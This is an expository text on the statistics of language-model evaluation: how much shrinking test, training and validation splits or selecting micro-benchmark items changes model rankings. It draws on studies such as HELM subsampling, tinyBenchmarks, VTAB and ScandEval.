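Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2024), which used the published results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, the share of the other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over all scenarios. A full evaluation takes about 65,000 answers per model. The researchers drew random samples of the items, recalculated the ranking from the stored answers, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

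The table shows the resulting trade-off from Stanford CRFM's *Efficient Benchmarking*, a tutorial for HELM users. The third column is the range around a model's real rank that contains its sampled rank 95 percent of the time.

| Items per scenario | Answers per model | Range of the rank (places) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | ±5 | 1/400 |
| 20 | 320 | ±4 | 1/200 |
| 50 | 800 | ±3 | 1/80 |
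| 200 | 3,200 | ±2 | 1/20 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | ±1 | 1/4 |
| all | about 65,000 | ±1 | full |

The ranges are cautious. According to the tutorial, no rank moved by more than two places in the researchers' own experiments. The errors in the paper are slightly larger than those in the table: six places for the smallest samples and two for the largest.

The first row does not show that a ten-item test set works, because ten items per scenario make 160 items in total. In the last two rows, quadrupling the number of answers does not narrow the range. Even with every answer included, models one place apart often swap places when the sample changes. Models two places apart keep their order more than 95 percent of the time with a quarter of the answers, and for models further apart a hundredth is enough. Perlitz and colleagues conclude that it is pointless to discuss which model leads HELM.

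Cutting items did much less harm than cutting scenarios. When the researchers redrew the scenarios instead of the items, leading pairs of models swapped places about 22 percent of the time. Counting each dataset within a scenario separately reduced this to 14 percent. They therefore advise against saving money by dropping whole datasets. For a fixed number of answers, they found that the ranking is more reliable if each answer comes from a new pairing of item and prompt than if the same items are run with all three of HELM's prompts.

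A ranking can also change when models are added or removed, even if the test items stay the same. The two leading models in the HELM data, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swap places depending on whether the list includes the smaller Cohere Medium. Cohere XXL beats Cohere Medium on every scenario, while davinci2 beats it on only some, so including Cohere Medium gives Cohere XXL more extra wins. ScandEval's mean rank score has a related weakness because it divides each score gap by the spread of all the models' scores. Adding several weak models to one dataset widens that spread, so the gaps on that dataset count for less.

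### Agent benchmarks with 5 to 30 tasks each

Hardy and colleagues ran a similar check on the nine agent benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They drew the same number of tasks from each benchmark, used the same tasks for every model, and gave each benchmark equal weight in the average. They then compared the resulting ranking with the one from all 1,117 tasks, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

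| Tasks per benchmark | Mean rank correlation with full data | Same model on top | Average change in rank (places) | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 7.2 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 76% | 5.1 | 88% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 4.1 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.954 | 91% | 3.3 | 76% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 2.4 | 63% |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, the ranking of the 54 models had a correlation of 0.932 with the ranking on the full test sets. Models still moved by four places on average, and in one subsample out of six a different model came first. With 30 tasks, the top model was almost always the same as on the full sets.

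These figures probably overstate how well small samples preserve the ranking, because each sample is part of the data it is compared with. Thirty tasks are 91 percent of AssistantBench and 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified Mini, so some agreement is automatic. Also, only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks. If each model's average covers only the benchmarks it ran on, a model tested mainly on easy ones will rank high in both the full data and every subsample. Hardy and colleagues say the agreement shows how much information a subsample keeps, not whether the full ranking is valid.

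### How to select informative items

Both studies drew items at random. Another approach is to select a small subset, often called a micro-benchmark, to predict how models would do on the whole benchmark. Selection starts from a group of source models that have already answered every item. The other models, whose results are to be predicted, are called target models.

Anchor Points, a method Vivek and colleagues published in 2024, looks for items that are hard or easy for the same models. For every pair of items, it calculates how closely the source models' confidence on one follows their confidence on the other. It then groups the items into one cluster for each item wanted in the subset, and keeps the most central item of each cluster. If the same models get each of 200 arithmetic questions wrong, one of those questions can represent the rest.

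tinyBenchmarks, by Polo and colleagues, also clusters the items but describes them with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a simple version, the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose one model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty and another's is one unit below. With *a* = 1, their chances of a correct answer are 73 and 27 percent, and with *a* = 3 they are 95 and 5 percent. The second item reveals much more about which model is better. tinyBenchmarks estimates such parameters from the source models' answers, treats them as coordinates, and picks the item closest to the centre of each cluster.

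Both methods need item-by-item results from many models on the full benchmark. Public leaderboards supply these for popular English benchmarks, but a suite's maintainers would first have to run many models on every item of a new Faroese dataset, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

### Which pairs of models can a small subset put in order?

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) compared these methods with random sampling on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They used stored results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on the others. In each of 50 trials, they randomly divided the models into source and target models and selected subsets of 10 to 1,000 items. Besides Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, they tested a method that spreads the selected items as widely as possible and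 two forms of stratified sampling.

They asked which pairs of models a subset puts in the right order, rather than how well it preserves the whole ranking. They grouped all pairs of target models by the gap between their accuracies on the full benchmark, in steps of half a point, and calculated the share of pairs in each group that the subset ordered the same way. Plotted against the gap, this share forms an agreement curve that starts near 50 percent, the level of chance, for almost equal models and rises towards 100 percent as the gap grows. The subset's minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap at which agreement reaches 80 percent.

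With ten items, no method reached 80 percent agreement on the order of two models when their scores differed by less than 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no ten-item subset ranked them correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

With only ten items, the choice of selection method mattered a great deal. On MMLU, random sampling needed a gap of 20 points between models, while tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5. On BIG-bench Hard, Anchor Points needed 6 points and the other methods about 15. An evaluator limited to ten items therefore gains a lot from selecting them well, provided that the models' scores are far apart.

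The advantage of selection methods over random sampling disappears as the subset grows. At around 250 items, random sampling was competitive with these methods on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-bench Hard, and the smallest detectable gap between models had fallen to about 2 points. With 500 items from MMLU-Pro, many methods, including random sampling, correctly ordered models 2 points apart more than 90 percent of the time. EuroEval's standard validation split has 256 items, so selecting them more elaborately would probably do little to improve its rankings.

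Anchor Points, the best method at ten items, was the worst at 1,000. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its clusters become too uneven. With 1,000 clusters, 47 percent contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark, so only 100 answers represented that half. The tinyBenchmarks clusters were more even, with 5 percent containing a single item and the largest tenth containing 21 percent of the benchmark.

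The 80 percent threshold comes from statistical power, but it is a much easier standard to meet than the usual one. A significance test with 80 percent power has to find a gap that is too large to be luck, whereas a subset only has to put the better model ahead. For a random subset of *n* items on which exactly one model is right a share *d* of the time, the gap needed for the correct order 80 percent of the time is roughly

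0.84 × √(*d*/*n*)

compared with 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*) for the significance test. If two models disagree on 21 percent of items, 256 items order them correctly 80 percent of the time when they are 2.4 points apart, and 2,048 items do so at 0.9 points. The corresponding minimum detectable differences are 8.0 and 2.8 points. For the same gap, getting the order right takes about an eleventh as many items as proving the difference. The price is that one such pair in five will be in the wrong order, and nothing in the ranking reveals which.

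### Why a high rank correlation can hide wrong comparisons

The results for HELM and the agent benchmarks seem to conflict with those of Yauney and colleagues, but the difference lies mostly in which models are being compared. Rank correlation counts all pairs equally. One common version, Kendall's tau, is

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in the wrong order)

Suppose a leaderboard has 40 models in ten groups of four. The groups are far apart, while the models within a group have almost the same accuracy. A small subset orders every pair from different groups correctly, but only half of the pairs within groups. Of the 780 pairs, 60 are within groups, so about 30 are in the wrong order and Kendall's τ is 0.92. Despite this high correlation, someone choosing among the four best models would learn nothing from the subset.

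The same effect appears in real data. When Anchor Points selected ten items, the rank correlation between those items and the full benchmark was 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard but only 0.43 on GPQA. On both benchmarks, the ten items could reliably order two models only if their accuracies differed by about 6 points or more. The correlation was lower on GPQA because more pairs of models were close in accuracy, with scores ranging from 21 to 45 percent, compared with 25 to 75 percent on BIG-bench Hard. A rank correlation from one collection of models is therefore weak evidence of how well the same subset would rank another collection.

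Small test sets with the same rank correlation can also differ in how reliably they order similar models. On MMLU-Pro, ten items chosen by tinyBenchmarks and ten random ones had the same rank correlation with the full benchmark, but the gap between two models had to be much larger for the random items to order them reliably.

In the agent study, the mean Kendall's tau for 15 tasks per benchmark was 0.80, which by the formula means that about 10 percent of model pairs were in the wrong order. With 54 models, that is around 140 of the 1,431 pairs. With 30 tasks per benchmark, about 80 pairs were still in the wrong order. These results look less encouraging than the correlations in the table, which use another version of rank correlation.

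Developers and users often choose between models of similar size, which tend to have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27 and 40 percent on MMLU-Pro, and 51 percent of the pairs were at most 5 points apart. With 10 or 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to order two models reliably, so none could do this for those pairs. The subsets may still order many of them correctly, since the better model may come out ahead 70 or 75 percent of the time when the gap is 4 points. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21 percent of the pairs were closer than that.

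Gaps between scores also explain why subsets often identify the strongest models but mix up those in the middle. In the same group of models, the leader was more than 5 points ahead of two-thirds of the others, while a model in the middle of the ranking differed by that much from only a third. However, the top two models on HELM often swap places, even though both are clearly better than most of the others.

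### An exact score takes more items than an order

Ranking two models that are far apart in accuracy takes a much smaller test set than measuring their exact accuracies. If two models are 10 points apart and disagree on 25 percent of items, about 70 random items are enough to put them in the right order 95 percent of the time. Measuring an accuracy of 70 percent with a margin of 2 points takes about 2,000 items. The advantage disappears for close pairs, because the number of items needed to order two models grows with the inverse square of the gap.

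Errors that affect all models equally, such as those from an unusually easy subset, also make scores inaccurate without changing the ranking. On MMLU-Pro, 100 items chosen by Anchor Points estimated each model's accuracy less well than 100 random items, but ordered pairs of models better. This happened because the selection removed errors that differ between models but left errors they share.

Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) found similar stability in *GISTBench* when they changed the scoring rule instead of the items. The benchmark tests how well models infer a person's interests from what that person has watched, read or rated. An interest counts as verified only if the person's history contains enough evidence for it, for example two deliberate actions such as likes, or three long viewings. Raising one of these thresholds can only reduce the number of verified interests, but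 the models' ranking remained stable when the researchers moved each threshold up or down by one.

Agent benchmarks rank models much more reliably than they score them. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of the scores, counting it as error when a set of tasks or a scaffold raises every model's score. Scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, score reliability stayed near zero as the number of tasks grew, even though the ranking became more reliable. A company that requires an agent to solve 80 percent of its tasks therefore cannot rely on a small benchmark just because it ranks agents well.

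### When better items help more than additional ones

Adding items also has limits when developers use a benchmark to guide training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 30 benchmarks help developers choose training data for a large model. A common shortcut is to train two small models on different data, compare their scores, and train the large model on the data that gave the higher score. The study measured how often small models ranked in the same order as models with about a billion parameters trained on the same data.

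They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Both are divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, how often the small models predicted the right order had a correlation of 0.79 with this ratio, but little correlation with signal or noise alone.

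Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from six benchmarks to test the effect of size. The signal-to-noise ratio of all six rose up to about 1,000 items, but for some it rose little after that. The largest benchmark was a set of more than 30,000 multiple-choice questions that they had generated with AutoBencher, which uses a language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles. Its ratio levelled off at around 2,000 items. A random subset of 300 items from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was less noisy than the entire AutoBencher set. A subset of 1,000 ARC-Easy items also predicted the order of the larger models more often than MMLU did, with less than a tenth as many items.

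These results do not contradict the square-root rule for the standard error, because the noise is of a different kind. The test items stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, so the measure leaves out the luck of which items are in the set. It can be pictured as

checkpoint variance = *V*(shift) + *V*(answers)/*n*

where *V*(answers) comes from individual answers that flip between checkpoints, and *V*(shift) from changes that affect many answers at once. More items average out the flips but not the shifts, much as they cannot average out a bad fine-tuning run in ScandEval. When the shifts dominate, more items of the same kind hardly help.

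Selecting better parts of a benchmark can help where adding items does not. Heineman and colleagues added MMLU's 57 subjects one by one, starting with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. The 16 best subjects had a higher ratio than the whole benchmark and predicted the order of the larger models 2.6 percentage points more often. For AutoBencher, six topics were enough, and the improvement was 5 percentage points. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. In 20 of MMLU's subjects, at least 5 percent of the questions contain errors, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

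Those 16 subjects are suited to comparing training data for small models, but a model selected or dropped on them has not been tested on the rest of MMLU's 57 subjects. The set of benchmarks that separate models well also changes as models improve. The ratio for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, fell from 8.7 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 for models with 32 billion.

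### Does the subset work for models that did not help to choose it?

A selected subset can match the full benchmark very closely for the models used to select it and still be inaccurate for others. A clear example is *ChartAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,440 questions about interactive charts, where a model has to hover, click or zoom to find the answer. Each question has two versions, one with the chart alone and one with it embedded in a dashboard. Because the strongest models are expensive to run, the researchers used the full results of eight cheaper pilot models to select 300 questions for each version.

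Their method searches for the subset with the lowest value of

5 × accuracy error + 2 × gap error + 2 × difficulty error + 1.2 × chart-type error

The accuracy error measures how far the pilot models' scores on the subset are from their scores on the full set, and the gap error does the same for the differences between the models' scores. The difficulty error compares the subset and the full set by how many questions none of the pilots solved, how many one solved, how many two solved, and so on. The last term compares the mix of chart types. The program adds one question at a time, choosing at random among the eight best candidates, weighted toward the best. It then tries up to 25,000 swaps between selected and unselected questions and keeps each swap that lowers the total.

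Huang and colleagues validated the result on the same eight pilot models. For the version with the chart alone, subset scores differed from full scores by an average of 0.06 percentage points and at most 0.21. A random draw of 300 questions would typically be off by about 2 points. A score on 300 questions can only move in steps of a third of a point, so an average error of 0.06 is close to the smallest possible. This shows that the search succeeded in matching the full scores of these eight models, but it doesn't show whether the subset also predicts the full score of a ninth.

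The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the subsets. These models had been left out of the selection so that the subsets would not be tailored to their answers. None of them ran on all 1,440 questions, so their subset scores cannot be checked against full scores. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 84.5 percent over the two versions, 18.5 points more than the next model, a lead far too large to be explained by the selection of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46.0 percent on the subsets, just behind Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which scored 47.5 percent on the full benchmark. If the subsets were random samples, Gemini's average would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the order of these two models is uncertain.

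Claude Opus 4.7 also shows a problem with using weaker models to select questions for stronger ones. On the charts without a dashboard, it scored 85.3 percent and the best pilot scored 75.3 percent, so it must have solved many questions that the best pilot failed. When all eight pilots fail a question, their answers don't indicate whether a stronger model would solve it. The method puts the right number of these questions in the subset but can choose among them only by chart type, so for this part of the score the subset is little better than a random one.

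Yauney and colleagues avoided circular validation by keeping source and target models separate, so the limits they found at ten items apply to models that had no influence on the selection. They also selected subsets from one half of each benchmark and checked them against the other half. When they selected across all subjects together, the subsets ordered models almost as well on the unseen items as on the items used for selection. Performance on unseen items was slightly worse when they selected separately within each subject, which shows that the selection had partly fitted the particular questions.

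Their random division of the models is still an easier test than practical use, because the source and target models came from the same leaderboard and had a similar range of abilities. In practice, a suite's developers select items today and use them to test models released next year. Perlitz and colleagues came closer to this situation with Flash-HELM, a version of HELM that needs less compute. They designed it with the original 37 models and tested it on seven models from a later release.

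Flash-HELM begins with 20 items per scenario. If a model appears to rank around 20th or lower, the evaluation stops, since its exact place matters little. Stronger models go on to 50, 200 and 1,000 items per scenario, and only a contender for first place gets the full benchmark. All seven new models ended up close to their full HELM ranks, with up to 200 times less computation. However, Flash-HELM draws its items at random, so the older models influenced only the stopping points. The test supports using more items for models near the top, but it provides little evidence about whether hand-picked items remain informative for new models.

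## What changes when the training and validation splits are cut?

Cutting the training split usually lowers a model's score, and some models lose more than others. The cut can therefore change which of two models scores higher, and adding test items will not correct this. Cutting the validation split makes it harder to tell when to stop training and which version of a model to keep.

### Learning curves that cross

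A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of training items. It typically rises steeply at first and then flattens. One simple formula with this shape is

accuracy = ceiling − shortfall × √(1,024/*n*)

where *n* is the number of training items, the ceiling is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited training data, and the shortfall is how far below the ceiling it is with 1,024 items.

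Suppose two models learn to classify the restaurant reviews from the earlier example. Model A saw many reviews in pretraining, so it learns the task quickly. Its ceiling is 80 percent and its shortfall is 10 points. Model B starts with less relevant knowledge but can learn finer distinctions. Its ceiling is 86 percent and its shortfall is 20 points.

| Training items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
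| 256 | 60.0% | 46.0% |
| 1,024 | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| 4,096 | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 | 77.1% | 80.2% |

The curves cross at about 2,840 training items. A scores four points higher than B on a suite that caps the training split at 1,024, but a company that trains on all 12,000 reviews would get three points more from B. A larger test set would only make the evaluator more confident that A is better, which is no longer true at 12,000 training items. If the cap lowered both models' scores equally, their order would not change.

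### What ScandEval's own curves show

Nielsen plotted learning curves for ten datasets when he chose ScandEval's training size. The curves for AngryTweets are in the main text, and the appendix has those for two more sentiment datasets, three for named entities and four for grammar. He judged by eye how well the models separated at 1,024 items and does not discuss whether any models change rank as the training set grows.

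The same ten models' scores in his experiment on transfer between languages show roughly how far apart they are. On the Danish tasks, the Danish model averaged 63.9 and the Arabic one 22.9. The Norwegian and Swedish models scored 46.3 and 45.8, each with a margin of about 3 points, and the English, Russian, Finnish and Dutch models all scored between 31.8 and 34.1. With 1,024 training items, the suite clearly distinguishes a Danish model from a Swedish one and a Swedish one from an English one, but it can't order the models within the two middle groups.

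These scores cannot show whether the models would rank differently with more training data. Testing that requires training the same models on two amounts of data, and some of the best evidence comes from image recognition.

### Eighteen image models at two training sizes

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) introduced VTAB, a set of 19 image classification tasks. In its main version, VTAB-1k, a model gets 1,000 labelled images per task. The researchers chose this size to measure how well a model adapts with a modest number of labelled images. They also ran all their models on the full datasets, some of which are far larger. The task of counting objects in computer-generated scenes, for example, has 70,000 images.

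The study compared 18 training methods on networks of similar size. One network started from random parameters, and the others were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Some of these learned from its labels, some from solving puzzles such as working out how far a photo had been rotated, and some from generating or reconstructing images.

The overall ranking barely changed. Of the 153 pairs of methods, only four changed order between 1,000 images and the full datasets, so Kendall's τ is about 0.95. The top three methods stayed the same, in the same order. The table shows the average accuracies of the four pairs that changed order.

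| Pair of methods | 1,000 images | Full datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining / BigGAN without labels | 42.1 / 44.0 | 75.4 / 68.2 |
| Relative patch location / Jigsaw | 50.8 / 51.1 | 83.1 / 83.0 |
| Exemplar / BigBiGAN | 57.5 / 59.1 | 84.8 / 83.3 |
| Exemplar with 10% of labels / Rotation with 10% of labels | 63.9 / 64.8 | 88.8 / 88.6 |

Only the first pair has a large gap at either size. The network without pretraining gained 33 points from the additional data and overtook BigGAN, an image generator, by 7 points. One would expect this crossing from the example of models A and B, since a model with little useful prior knowledge has the most to gain from training items.

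There is also some support for Nielsen's argument for a small training split. Among the 11 strongest methods, average scores spanned 16.7 points when training used 1,000 images and only 7.2 points when it used the full datasets.

The average is stable, but results on individual tasks change a lot. On the counting task with 1,000 images, BigBiGAN, another image generator, ranked first of the 18 methods at 53.9 percent. On the full dataset it reached 95.2 percent but fell to 14th place. The network without pretraining went from 38.5 to 99.7 percent. So someone who needs a model for one task should be much more cautious about a capped result than someone looking at an average over 19 tasks.

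Low scores on small training sets can also come partly from training settings that suit the data badly. In their main comparison, Zhai and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings per task. When they tried 100 random combinations for the best models, the leading method with 1,000 images rose from 48.2 to 96.2 percent on the counting task, and a different method ranked first overall. ScandEval uses the same learning rate and batch size for every model, which keeps the comparison simple but may suit some models better than others.

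Researchers still use VTAB-1k. For example, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates its methods on this benchmark because every model adapts with the same amount of labelled data.

### Truncated tables and the contest between trees and networks

Researchers have argued for years about whether neural networks can beat tree-based models on tabular data, where each item is a row with columns such as age, income or blood pressure. Tree-based models combine many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the columns. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree-based models with four neural networks on 45 datasets. They cut every training set with more than 10,000 rows to 10,000, which left about 1 percent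 of the 940,160 rows in Higgs, a physics dataset.

Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree-based models beat neural networks on datasets of around 10,000 items, however long the networks were tuned. They repeated the comparison with a cap of 50,000 on the 14 tasks that had enough data, and in most cases the networks came closer to the trees. They describe this trend cautiously because so few datasets were large enough, and they leave a rigorous study to others. Their abstract limits the main finding to the smaller size, though their title doesn't mention it.

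A later benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), does not truncate its 51 datasets, which have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The researchers tested 16 models, and *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 27 by June 2026. With ordinary tuning, the tree-based CatBoost came first. When the researchers combined several tuned versions of each model, the neural network TabM came first, ahead of the tree-based LightGBM.

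The order was different on smaller datasets. TabPFNv2 is a pretrained network that reads the training rows as context, much as a language model reads examples in a prompt, and it accepts at most 10,000 of them. On the 33 datasets within its limits, it beat the other models by a large margin. A benchmark that cut every dataset to 10,000 rows could include TabPFNv2 everywhere and might well put it first, though it would be no use to someone who wants to learn from 100,000 rows. (Two of the TabArena researchers also helped to develop TabPFNv2.)

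This comparison is weaker evidence about caps than VTAB's, because the 33 datasets are not shortened copies of the larger ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared CatBoost with TabPFN-3, a newer version of TabPFN, on two lending tasks. CatBoost won on only one dataset per task, and both were large, with 307,511 and 58,862 rows. But size varied together with other traits, such as the number of columns, so size alone may not explain CatBoost's wins.

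*ScoringBench* (2026) uses at most 2,400 training and 600 test rows per dataset, and warns that this may slightly favour models that read the data as context, because under the cap models such as XGBoost cannot make use of larger training sets. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) raises a similar concern for insurers, who may have millions of rows, while common academic benchmarks often have between 1,000 and 100,000.

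### Is a shortened dataset like a naturally small one?

The designers of a benchmark suite could justify a training cap by pointing out that many users have only about 1,000 labelled items. This reasoning depends on 1,000 items drawn from a large dataset behaving like a dataset that was small from the start. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) tested this assumption for seven methods of generating artificial table rows. It ranked the methods on four small clinical datasets, then on eight larger datasets cut to about the same sizes.

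The rankings of methods on the clinical and shortened datasets agreed only moderately. For each clinical dataset, the average Kendall's τ with the eight shortened datasets was between 0.57 and 0.64, so about four of the 21 pairs of methods were in a different order. For individual pairs of datasets, τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.90. Variants of SMOTE, a simple method, ranked first on almost all the shortened datasets, but another method won or tied for first place on three of the four clinical datasets.

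The study used only four small datasets, and methods that generate data may behave differently from methods that classify it. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about applying ScandEval's findings to languages with little data. A Norwegian dataset cut from 107,085 items to 1,024 probably covers a wider range of sources than 1,024 items collected from the only Faroese website that had them.

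### Why small training sets make runs less repeatable

Two fine-tuning runs of the same model with different random seeds start with different values in the added output layer and see the items in a different order. A large training set tends to reduce the effect of these differences, because the items rule out most of the wrong ways to separate the classes. With about a thousand items, many solutions fit the training data equally well but disagree on new items. The run is also short. In ScandEval, one pass through the training split takes 32 steps, and the learning rate takes 100 steps to reach its full value, so the model has seen every item three times by then.

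If this explanation is right, models with less relevant pretraining should vary more, because they depend more on the fine-tuning. Nielsen's transfer experiment is consistent with this. On the Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Icelandic tasks, the model pretrained on the language in question had an average margin of 1.4 points over its ten runs, while the other nine models averaged 2.2. The difference was largest on the Swedish tasks, where the Swedish model had a margin of 1.4 points and the German model 4.2. If ScandEval divides by √10 when computing margins, as its release notes suggest, single runs had a standard deviation of roughly 6.7 points for the German model and 2.3 for the Swedish one.

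Those margins also include the effect of redrawing the test set in each run. But all the models in a run had the same test items, so redrawing is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The experiment used only one training size, so it does not show how much steadier the German model would become with 10,000 items. Zhai and colleagues found a related pattern on two of their image tasks, where pretrained networks were much less sensitive to training settings than those trained from scratch.

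Averaging over ten seeds removes most of this variation from ScandEval's scores, but a developer who fine-tunes the German model once could easily get a result 7 points above or below the published average.

### What 256 validation items can and cannot decide

ScandEval stops fine-tuning when the validation error has not improved for 90 steps. With only 256 validation items, some of the variation in that error is random. If an early measurement is low by chance, later ones may not fall below it, and training stops while the model is still improving. Training can also run too long if a later measurement is low by chance and restarts the count.

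The same noise affects a developer's choice between versions of a model. Suppose one version's true accuracy is one point higher than another's, and they differ on 10 percent of items, with one right and the other wrong. On 256 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the better version scores higher only about 69 percent of the time. With 2,048 items, it would score higher 92 percent of the time.

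Picking the highest score also makes that score too optimistic. If ten versions are equally good and any two disagree on 10 percent of items, the one that scores highest on 256 validation items will appear, on average, 2.2 points better than it is, purely by chance. On 2,048 items, the exaggeration would be 0.8 points. A separate test split removes the exaggeration from the reported score but doesn't correct a poor choice of version.

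Developers of neural networks use the validation split to decide when to stop each training run, which inflates every version's validation score before any comparison between versions. Van der Goot proposes a fourth part of the data, a tuning split, used only to decide when to stop. The developer compares versions on the validation split, which no longer influences training, and uses the test split once at the end. To avoid wasting labelled data, the developer can add the tuning split to the training items for the final run and use the validation split to decide when to stop.

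He tried this with two parsers on nine datasets, using 1,000 sentences each for tuning, validation and testing. Adding the tuning split changed which settings looked best on all nine datasets for one parser and on six for the other. Final test scores differed by at most 0.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The tuning split therefore made the validation score more trustworthy but did not improve the parser.

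That result does not show that 256 items are enough to choose a model, because 1,000 parsed sentences provide far more information than 256 tweets with one label each. Splitting ScandEval's 256 validation items in half would raise the standard error of an accuracy near 70 percent from 2.9 to 4.1 percentage points. Taking 256 items from the training split instead would leave only 768 for training.

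Larger studies have also avoided relying on small validation splits. VTAB-1k divides its 1,000 images into 800 for training and 200 for validation, but in the main comparison Zhai and colleagues chose the training settings on each dataset's regular, larger validation set. They admit that this is somewhat unrealistic, since anyone with so many labelled images would train on them, but using the larger sets greatly reduced noise. They also cite earlier work in which a small validation set led to the same conclusions.

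Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. Erickson and colleagues divide the non-test rows into eight parts and train eight times, leaving out a different part for validation each time, so that every row is used to choose the model. When they used a single validation split instead, the results greatly underestimated all the models and favoured those that already combine several models internally. Part of the gain from cross-validation comes from averaging the eight trained models rather than from better selection. For ScandEval, the same method would use all 1,280 training and validation items for both purposes, but it would require eight times as many training runs.

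EuroEval currently reports results on the validation split by default, which raises another problem for fine-tuned models. If the same 256 items are also used to decide when to stop training, the reported score will be somewhat too high. Prompting involves no training, so prompted models' scores are not inflated in this way.

### Encoders against generative models

The training cap matters most when a benchmark compares two kinds of model that use the training split differently. The 2024 version of ScandEval compared generative models, which were given 2 to 12 examples in the prompt, with encoders fine-tuned on 1,024 items. An encoder, such as BERT, turns text into numbers, and fine-tuning trains it to produce labels from them.

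Nielsen and colleagues treat prompt examples as training data to keep the two procedures as similar as possible. For theoretical support, they cite von Oswald and colleagues (2023), whose work suggests that a model can carry out something like training steps while it reads a prompt. As a rule of thumb, they included as many examples as they could without favoring models that can read longer texts. The long passages in the Norwegian question-answering dataset left room for only two examples.

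They found that encoders can do significantly better than much larger generative models, depending on the language. The table shows the best model of each kind by mean rank score, where lower is better.

| Language | Best encoder | Best generative model |
|---|---|---|
| English | DeBERTa-v3-large, 1.09 | GPT-4 (June 2023), 1.44 |
| Danish | AI Sweden's RoBERTa-large, 1.39 | GPT-4 (June 2023), 1.24 |
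| Icelandic | mDeBERTa-v3-base, 1.33 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1.34 |

Encoders also led in Norwegian, Dutch, German and Faroese, while generative models led in Swedish. The generative models are from 2023 and 2024 and long out of date, so the table doesn't help in choosing a model now. But any later comparison of this kind has the same problem with training size.

Prompt examples have a similar role to training data, but the amounts were not equal. The encoder learned from 85 times as many sentiment items as the generative model saw in any one prompt, and from 512 times as many Norwegian questions. Equalizing the data would mean fine-tuning the generative models on the 1,024 items too, or giving the encoders only a dozen. The tabular benchmarks come closer to equal data, because TabPFNv2 reads all the training rows that its competitors learn from.

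One argument for the unequal comparison is that it resembles how people use the models. Someone with a thousand labelled tweets can fine-tune a small encoder cheaply, while many users of a large commercial model only write a prompt. The ScandEval results help those users decide whether labelling a thousand items is worth the effort.

The encoder's advantage over a prompted generative model would probably depend on the number of labelled examples. A company with 12,000 labelled reviews could expect to train a better encoder than the one ScandEval tested, while the prompted model would still see 12 examples. With only 50 labelled reviews, the encoder would lose most of its advantage. EuroEval's Faroese sentiment dataset has only 74 training items, so a generative model that beats an encoder there may do so because the encoder had too little training data.

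Generative models did best at question answering, where they were given only two to four examples, and relatively poorly at grammar, where they were given 12, so most of that difference must come from the tasks or from what the models learned in pretraining. The cap on training data may also have contributed by limiting the encoders' performance. Nielsen had already found 1,024 training items too few for the full ScandiQA dataset, so more training data might still have improved the encoders considerably.

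## Can a score on a resized dataset be compared with a score on the original?

A smaller training split usually lowers a fine-tuned model's score, but a score on a resized dataset may differ from a score on the original for other reasons too. If a suite draws its test items at random from the original test split and changes nothing else, the two scores differ only by chance, and a margin of error accounts for the difference. Changes to the content, difficulty or splits can make the scores differ by ten points or more, and a margin of error does not account for these changes.

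resized score − original score = chance difference + systematic difference

The chance difference comes from prediction noise and from which items the suite happened to keep. Over many repeated draws, it would average out to zero, leaving only the systematic difference. A larger test set makes the chance difference smaller, which allows a more precise estimate of the systematic difference but doesn't reduce it.

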